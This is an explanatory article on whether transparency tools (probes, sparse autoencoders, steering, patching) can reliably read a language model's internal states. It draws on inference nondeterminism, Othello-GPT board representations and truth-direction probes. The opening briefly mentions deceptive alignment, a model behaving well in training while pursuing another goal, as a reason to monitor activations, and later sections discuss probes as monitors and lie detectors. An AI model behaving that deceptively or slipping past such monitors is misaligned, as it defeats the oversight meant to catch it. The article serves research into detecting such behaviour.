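# Do AI models have stable internal states that transparency tools can read?

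## What transparency tools assume about a model's internals

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers from the input text. Transparency tools examine those numbers, and not only the finished text, to learn about the model, such as whether it represents a statement as true or a request as harmful. Work of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained small classifiers to identify grammatical categories, semantic roles or sentence length from the internals of language-processing networks.

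Much of the current interest in transparency tools comes from AI safety. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that the testers thought of. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust against failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for warning signs. But this reasoning is also output, and it may leave out some of what led to the answer, so developers want evidence from inside the model as well.

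All these tools depend on some kind of stability. In an early paper on probing, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A thermometer is useful because the same height of mercury corresponds to the same temperature at different times and places. Whether the numbers inside a language model are stable in this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on which numbers we mean.

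### Where a language model's state is

Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that define the model. They stay the same for every user and every input until the developer updates the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and an input, and it computes new ones for each token.

In a transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each token starts as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. After layer ℓ the sum is

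h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting list and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the two modules at each layer. Most transparency tools take their readings from this stream, because it accumulates what all the earlier layers have written.

Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens. At every layer, the model multiplies each token's residual stream by learned matrices to get a key and a value. It then computes a query for a later token, compares it with the earlier tokens' keys, and gives the later token a mixture of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The software stores the keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The term "internal state" covers the activations at a given layer and token position, together with the cached keys and values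 that the model can still read.

The cache saves time but adds no memory of its own, because if the operator deletes it and feeds in the same text, the model computes the same keys and values again. When a user returns to a conversation after a week, only the weights and the text need to have been kept.

Mamba, a recurrent model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, carries a fixed-size state from token to token and partly overwrites it at each step. Everything the model retains about earlier text is compressed into that state, so that is where a tool should look for it. A transformer instead keeps a cache that grows with the conversation. Its residual stream at the latest token can lack information that attention will fetch from the cache one layer later, and a tool that reads only that token will miss it.

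The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes dispositional mental states from occurrent ones. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because they hold it even when asleep, whereas a judgment they are making at this moment is occurrent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) places dispositional states in a neural network's weights and occurrent states in its activations. Transparency tools mostly read activations, which cannot be stable in the way a stored file is, because the model discards them and computes new ones. But the relation between input and activations can be stable, if the activations shift in the same way whenever the input has a certain property.

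### Running the same input twice

Transparency tools assume, at a minimum, that the same input gives the same activations each time. In theory, it does. Randomness normally enters at the last step, when the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. A user can remove it by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always choose the most probable token.

In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which reports a test of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The lab gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gave Feynman's birthplace,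 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The differences arise because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and its low-level routines, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The number of requests the server is handling therefore changes the last digits of every user's activations. When the lab substituted kernels that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang,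 a widely used serving program, built on this work.

Hardware also affects a model's output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with the models always picking the most probable token. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. In one pair of runs that diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave them 46.64% and 46.65% and so chose "have". Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to how a GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and disputes it, because repeating the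 same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gives exactly the same result.

The consequences for transparency tools are modest. While two runs share the same text, their activations differ only by accumulated rounding error. That error can move a probability by a few points, so a reading near an alarm threshold could fall on either side of it, but a reading far from the threshold should stay on the same side. Once a single token differs, the runs have different inputs, and there is no reason to expect their activations to agree. A developer who wants to check an old reading should save the exact tokens and rerun the model on them, because asking the question again may produce different text.

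### Probes, steering and patching

The simplest reading tool is the linear probe. A researcher takes sentences with known labels (true and false ones, for instance), runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer and token, and fits a classifier that multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose that the layer had only two numbers, a and b, and that the fitted probe was

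score = 2a − b − 3.

A sentence with activations (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 3 = 2. The standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this to a probability of about 0.88 that the sentence is true. A sentence with activations (1, 2) scores −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05. Suppose that sentences on another topic have all their activations shifted by (−1, +1). A true sentence that would have given (3, 1) now gives (2, 2), so its score falls to −1 and its probability to about 0.27. The probe then rates a true sentence as probably false, even though the arithmetic is correct.

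The coefficients (2, −1) define a direction in activation space along which the activations move when the property changes. The linear representation hypothesis is that such directions exist. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction φ, the projection of the activations onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting φ influences the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, directions are the best description of every concept, and the activations are roughly a weighted sum of them. In the weak version, at least some concepts work this way. The survey cites the success of probes and steering across many models and concepts as support for the weak version. It also lists many counterexamples, including algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations, and treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

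Researchers look for directions in a model's activations because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for many directions at once. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, usually gets a human-readable label.

With enough capacity and training examples, a probe can learn a task itself, so its high accuracy may reveal little about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can only predict them by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control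 task. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had higher selectivity than MLP probes at similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers favour simple probes.

The right control depends on what else a probe could pick up. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch them in. States from early in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper trains other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, where an AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a similar control to small tasks with a known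 right answer, in both transformers and Mamba models. On parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even), control probes stayed at 50% while the real ones reached at least 99.97%. This is very clean evidence of decoding, though the tasks are much simpler than telling truth from falsehood.

Even a good probe doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. One way to test this is steering, in which the researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model is running and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the example above, adding (2, −1) to the false sentence's activations, (1, 2), gives (3, 1), the activations of the true one. The probe's score rises from −3 to 2 by arithmetic alone, so the researcher learns whether the model uses the direction only from what it writes next.

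Activation patching doesn't require a direction in activation space. A researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then copies the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carried something the answer depended on.

Negative results from such experiments are harder to interpret. If researchers delete a direction and the behaviour survives, the model may hold the same information somewhere else. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be only one of several structures involved. *Refit the Probe* gives a similar warning in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

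### Five claims in one assumption

The assumption that internal states are stable enough to read breaks down into five claims:

1. The property can be decoded: a classifier can predict it from the activations.
2. The model uses it: changing the activations in the relevant way changes what the model does.
3. The reading keeps its meaning across inputs, including topics, styles and lengths of conversation that were absent when the researcher built the tool.
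4. The pattern recurs across training runs: a second model, trained from scratch with different random choices, has it too.
5. The reading survives an update: after the developer trains the same model further, the old tool still works.

Evidence for one of these assumptions is weak evidence for the others. Researchers have found probes that decode a concept accurately even though steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. A direction can also influence behaviour on the tested prompts but represent something else on other prompts. And a direction that survives an update may not recur in the same place in a fresh training run, because the update starts from the existing weights.

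*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation, meaning the internal pattern that carries it, and its content, meaning the thing in the world that it stands for. The word "feature" can mean either. A direction that activates reliably on new inputs is a stable vehicle, but its content may still have changed. Two training runs could also produce models that represent the same content, such as the colour red, in unrelated places.

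Whether a tool gives consistent results is a separate question from whether a model's states are stable. A researcher could fit a probe or sparse autoencoder twice to the same model, changing only the text sample or the random seed. If the results differ, the model's states may still be stable, but the method may be unable to identify them reliably. This is easy to confuse with recurrence across training runs, which compares separately trained models.

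What a transparency tool must assume about a model's internals depends on how it is used. A company that uses a probe to flag conversations when the score passes a threshold needs a property that can be decoded and a score that keeps its meaning across whatever users type. The company doesn't need proof that the model uses the property, although a signal that merely accompanies harmful requests is more likely to fail when the requests change. A refitted probe can have different coefficients, as long as both probes catch the same requests. The requirements are stricter for a feature dictionary whose labels are supposed to list the model's own concepts, because a second dictionary of the same model should contain the same concepts.

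Representation engineering combines reading with control. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *Representation Engineering*, which studies patterns across populations of neurons rather than the connections between individual neurons. In their basic method, the researcher writes prompts that bring out a concept, for example by asking the model to consider the amount of honesty in a passage, then records the activations and fits a linear model to them. For a process the model carries out, such as lying, the researcher contrasts prompts that require it with prompts that don't. The researcher can then use the resulting direction to monitor or steer the model. Zou and colleagues report that their methods for raising honesty improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model. This result supports the claim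 that the model uses what the method finds. It is weaker evidence about whether the representation is stable, because the researcher finds the direction with one kind of prompt and then applies it to ordinary text.

The most demanding proposal is Chalmers's "thought logging", a system that would record all the most relevant propositional attitudes of an AI over time. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as belief or desire, towards something that can be true or false. A thought log would need stable readings of the concepts involved, how they are arranged, and the attitude the system takes. Concepts alone are not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. Even the whole proposition is not enough, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal. Chalmers presents thought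 logging as a long-term project on which partial progress should be possible. To avoid disputes over whether AI systems have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have. What it takes for a state to count as a belief is a further problem.

| Tool | Decodable | Used by the model | Same meaning across inputs | Recurs in a retrained model | Survives an update | Same answer when refitted |
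|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe as a monitor | yes | helpful | yes | no | if kept in service | no |
| Feature dictionary | yes | if it is to explain behaviour | yes | if labels are to carry over | if reused | yes |
| Representation engineering | yes | yes, for control | yes | no | if reused | no |
| Thought log | yes | yes | yes | no | if the log spans an update | yes |
| One-off patching study | no | yes, on the inputs tested | no | no | no | nothing to refit |

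A law that requires a developer to disclose documents or test results doesn't depend on any of these claims, because it deals with paperwork and behaviour rather than activations.

### When a reading counts as valid

The table assumes that there is something in the network to be right or wrong about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend that premise in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that explains models through their internal causes. They argue that a network that does well on data it has never seen must have learned some regularity in its training data, and that a regularity by definition allows a shorter description. They conclude that the network's internal computations have structure, that this structure is already an implicit explanation of why the model gives the outputs it does, and that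 the researcher's job is to extract that explanation.

From this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi derive a standard they call explanatory faithfulness. The intermediate steps of an explanation have to match the model's activations layer by layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. Predicting the model's outputs is not enough, since two different algorithms can produce the same ones. The argument also needs the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the premise that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this a conjecture and hold that the project is intractable without it.

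The first half of the argument is stronger than the second, because it is hard to see how a network could generalise with no internal regularity. But a short description may not be one people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede this when they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The standard also leaves open whether a model's internal states are stable, because an explanation can be faithful over one distribution of inputs and fail outside it.

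They also argue that the network's own explanation is unique. Williams and colleagues disagree and expect networks to allow several useful decompositions, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one. If so, two tools could give different accounts of one model and both be useful. An engineer looking for a way to steer the model can tolerate that, but it is a real difficulty for a thought log, or for anyone who wants to say in court what a model represented.

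In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) replace the search for a true decomposition with the question of what evidence a researcher needs before claiming that activations map onto some structure that stays the same. They work through the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level ladder of causal claims, using refusal as the example.

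Claims about a model's internals fall into three levels. The lowest is association. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer. The layer may not compute refusal, though, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The second level is intervention. If replacing the activations at one spot (patching) changes how often the model refuses, then that spot influences refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish what happens with new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The highest level is counterfactual claims about a single case, such as which change in the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that got through. An answer holds for that one run, and extending it to others requires an account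 of how the model's parts fit together. Patching studies usually support claims at the second level. Probes support only the first, as does a feature dictionary whose labels merely predict when each feature is active.

Evidence at the right level must also single out one answer, a condition statisticians call identifiability. Often researchers can only narrow the answer to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that no available test can tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Telling apart hypotheses about a language model similarly requires the right variation in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no method can separate a direction for sentiment from a direction for topic, however well it scores.

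On this account, a valid mapping requires the researcher to state the exact quantity being estimated, the interventions that would test it, and the alternatives that the evidence cannot exclude. One objection is that probes and steering often work without any of this, and proponents of "pragmatic" interpretability are content to judge tools by measurable results. Joshi and colleagues accept that such results are real, but reply that developers cannot tell from success on a benchmark when it will carry over to new conditions, whereas a stated assumption at least gives them something to check. They acknowledge that the theory leaves open the practical question of whether the assumptions hold for a deployed model.

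## The board state inside a network trained on Othello moves

The board game Othello gives researchers an exact record of the state a model ought to be tracking, which ordinary text doesn't. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A short program can work out the whole board from a list of moves, and every legal next move from the board.

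In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a network trained only to predict sequences also forms an internal model of the process that produces them. They trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and a 512-number residual stream, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, so the training data don't include the board, the disc colours or the rules. On new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

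Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of Othello's four possible opening moves and trained another network without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and probes with a hidden layer, which can combine activations in nonlinear ways. As a control, they fitted both kinds to an untrained copy of the network. The table gives the share of squares that the probes got wrong, from the best layer to the worst.

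| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% to 28.9% | 20.4% to 23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% to 26.4% | 1.7% to 11.3% |

The untrained network serves a similar purpose to a control task. Probes do better than chance on it because even random weights pass on some information about which squares the players have used. Training the network barely helped the linear probes, but it cut the nonlinear probes' error rate from about 26% to 1.7% at the seventh layer. Accuracy also depended on how long a square had been in its current state. For probes of moderate size, it peaked some moves after the last change and was lower immediately after the change and much later in the game.

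To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose that E6 holds a white disc and the researcher wants the network to continue as if the disc were black. Starting at a middle layer, the researcher adjusts the activations x at the last token by gradient descent,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board and α is the step size. The probe itself stays fixed. The network computes the next layer from the adjusted activations, and the researcher repeats the adjustment there and at every later layer. A single edit is rarely enough, because the next layer also draws on information from before the edit and can restore the old disc.

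If the network uses the encoded board, its predictions should now match the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. In 1,000 such tests, Li and colleagues compared the network's N highest-ranked moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 tests, which used altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards cannot have occurred in training, so the network must be doing something more general than recalling familiar positions.

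### "Mine" and "theirs"

Because the linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same trained network. They found it by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

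Three moves show the difference. Suppose Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5 and captures D5, White plays C6 and recaptures it, and Black plays D6 and captures it again. The black disc on C5 and the white disc on E4 keep their colors. Suppose also that the network has a direction for each square, along which +1 means "mine" (the disc belongs to the player about to move) and −1 means "theirs".

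| Last move | Next to play | Reading for C5 (black) | Reading for E4 (white) | Colour that +1 stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black C5 | White | −1 | +1 | white |
| White C6 | Black | +1 | −1 | black |
| Black D6 | White | −1 | +1 | white |

In every row, +1 means "mine". An analyst who assumes the direction represents colour will see +1 switch from white to black and back to white, although neither disc has changed.

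This also explains why the linear probes failed. Let m be the reading, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc is then t × m, where +1 is black. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of t and m, and no weighted sum gives the right colour for all four combinations of their values. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

With the new labels, linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. Linear probes for colour reached 75.0% at best, and nonlinear ones 98.7%. Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by shifting the network's activations along the relevant direction at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02, compared with 2.73 without an edit. They also found that some attention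 heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. Since the rules are the same for both players, a network that represents the board relative to the current player can reuse one set of calculations on every turn.

An observer can predict much of an Othello board without working out any captures, so a probe's score needs a stricter baseline than an untrained network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses how well the true board can be predicted from the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. On Othello-GPT, a linear probe for colour scored 0.745, below this baseline. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 0.986, which is 92% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. Most of the information that captures add to the board is therefore linearly represented in the activations.

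The direction kept its meaning throughout, and it seemed unstable because of the variable the analysts had chosen. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In their example, a neuron that stores the square of a distance looks like a nonlinear representation of distance, but Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance. When a reading seems to change its meaning, it helps to check whether the change depends in a regular way on something else, such as whose turn it is. But an analyst who tries enough relabellings will eventually find one that fits by chance, so a new variable needs tests that it could fail. The labels "mine" and "theirs" passed such tests on held-out games and again when the researchers edited the board.

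### Other architectures and other games

Nanda and colleagues and *How High Is 0.6?* both used the weights that Li and colleagues released. To see whether other networks behave similarly, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to predict two moves in a row.

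Yuan and Søgaard compared pairs of models instead of fitting a probe for each square. They gave both models the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's. After mapping, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the pair of models, the dataset and whether the method had matched examples to learn from.

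They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top prediction on random games was still illegal 27% to 38% of the time. They also report no comparison with untrained networks. Since even random weights preserve information about which squares the players have used, two networks could match well without either encoding captures. The study does show that many transformer designs can learn legal play. A 2023 study by Hazineh and colleagues offers more direct evidence about the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

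*MetaOthello* (2026) also changes the game, using variants that differ in the starting board, the legal moves or how a move updates the board. According to the summary of its results in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), activations for a game and for a copy with renamed moves match after an approximately orthogonal transformation. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the activations but preserves distances and angles. Two games can therefore share an internal geometry even though their individual directions differ, and a probe trained on one would need the same transformation before it worked on the other.

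### A board model or many local rules

Researchers can read the board state from the network without knowing how the network computes it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, members of a training programme run by Neel Nanda argue that Othello-GPT has no compact algorithm for updating the board. They think the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board and usually right.

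When a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one of these rules pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a mistake if B4 or C4 is in fact "mine", and the reading then takes longer to become correct because the error is only fixed in later layers. The researchers also found 610 neurons that respond almost exactly to particular groups of disc patterns that make the same move legal. Neurons of this kind in three of the later layers covered about 75% of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. The researchers acknowledge that the network may also have a single succinct algorithm alongside these rules.

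Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the board model from another angle. If a network has learned to think of move sequences in terms of boards, they reasoned, it should carry this habit over to new tasks. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored the network's answers on other sequences in two ways:

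- Sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer.
- Sequences that lead to different boards should get answers that differ across the sets of labels.

On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

A transformer that predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer, given the same 100 examples, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello therefore did not improve the network's score for treating the same board alike, and it made the network worse at telling different boards apart. Two recurrent networks and two versions of Mamba also scored well below perfect, although Othello training did make them better at treating the same board alike.

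Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves. The transformer distinguished boards with different legal moves better (0.63) than boards with the same legal moves (0.46), and the other four architectures showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained networks to output the full board, the predicted board often had wrong discs but the right legal moves. Details that don't affect the legal moves are of little use to a network trained to predict those moves.

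A network can represent every square correctly and still score lower on the second test. Random labels treat two boards that differ by one disc as unrelated, but a network that stores each square separately will tend to give similar boards similar answers. The inputs were also limited to 210 orderings of ten opening moves that all lead to one board. The first score is stronger evidence against a board model. If the network relied only on the board when it learned a new task, the order of the moves that produced it would make no difference.

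Vafa and colleagues' own transfer results are more favourable. Othello training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the new task of saying whether the board held more black or white discs. The training also helped with two other questions about where the discs were. The network had evidently learned a good deal about the board, even though it didn't treat each board as a single unit.

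One would also expect local rules from this architecture. A game can last 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in the late layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed for previous tokens. The network must work out much of the board afresh for each move, running many checks in parallel. A commenter on the LessWrong report points out that even a textbook circuit for adding two numbers looks like a mass of unrelated local operations when they all run at once.

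The two findings are compatible. The rules describe how the network computes the board, while the probes and edits show that the result is readable and that later layers use it. If the rules are wrong for an unusual position, the reading will be wrong too, but it can still mean the same thing across the positions the rules handle well. Even at 99.6% accuracy per square, about 23% of boards would contain at least one wrong square if errors were independent (1 − 0.996⁶⁴).

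Nanda and colleagues found that readings get less accurate towards the end of a game. From about move 30, the network also sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests a shortcut that doesn't need every square. Yet when they edited the network's internal board state in positions after move 30, errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. A monitor that reads this board state would therefore track something the network uses, but in late positions it could miss another route to the same prediction.

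The Othello experiments leave some of the other stability claims largely untested. The most precise probe results come from one set of weights, and the experiments don't check whether a probe still works after further training. The LessWrong researchers also worry that the network isn't typical of language models, because its 25 million parameters are too many for such a simple game and leave room for a great many special rules.

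The bigger difference is that the full board state in Othello is known. A program can label every square in every position, so researchers could tell that the colour probes were failing and that "mine" and "theirs" worked better. The rules also determine exactly which moves should become legal after an edit. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model should represent when it reads a paragraph, and people may disagree about the correct labels. If a probe fails on a language model, the model may lack the concept, represent it in different terms or represent it unstably, and the researcher has no equivalent of Othello's rules for telling these apart.

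## Truth directions across statements and tasks

Simple factual statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", are the closest equivalent in ordinary text to Othello's known board, because nobody disputes whether they are true. Researchers have used thousands of them to test whether a language model has an internal marker of truth. Such a marker would be useful for safety, because a monitor could flag answers in which the model asserted something its own activations marked as false. But the marker would have to work on whatever the model writes, so the same direction in its activations would need to separate true from false across topics, grammatical forms and tasks.

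### Searching for truth without labels

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, which is a problem for questions whose answers people don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-no question, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations for both. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. It then fits a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising the average of

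L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss would not work alone, because a probe could make it zero by giving both texts a probability of 0. For the question "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0 and 0 give 1. The total is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Since either text can be the one given 1, CCS sorts the answers into two groups without establishing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each test with whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

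Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS got 71.2% of answers right. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS doesn't simply read off the answer the model is about to give. It is weaker evidence that the model knows the right answer when it gives a wrong one, because putting correctly answered questions at the start had much the same effect on the model's answers.

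The CCS loss doesn't refer to truth, so a probe can minimise it equally well by tracking any property that belongs to exactly one text in each pair, such as being the answer most people would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that once CCS has removed the difference in wording, it detects the next most prominent difference between the texts, which may not be the model's knowledge.

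### Why negation breaks a truth probe

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead used labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), training a small neural network on the activations of true and false statements. It classified statements accurately even on a topic left out of its training, but all the training statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both this classifier and CCS and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They used LLaMA 30B, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper on LessWrong. Just inserting "not" into the statements broke Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20% in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Levinstein and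 Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned something that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark replied later in 2023 with *The Geometry of Truth*. They found that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and new types of statement, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. It was therefore unclear whether the model had one general truth direction or several narrow ones.

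Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions were enough to explain the failure. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative but lower if they are negated.

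Suppose that activations had only two numbers, x and y, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). Four sentences about Paris would then look like this:

| Sentence | τ | p | Activation (x, y) | Affirmative-only probe, x + y | General direction, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
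| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

In the two affirmative sentences, x and y rise and fall together, so a probe fitted to those sentences weights x and y equally and adds them. In the negated sentences, x and y cancel, so the true sentence gets the same score as the false one. If the researcher fits all four sentences and gives y its own direction, the part of the signal that flips with "not" no longer affects the general direction, and x alone classifies every sentence correctly.

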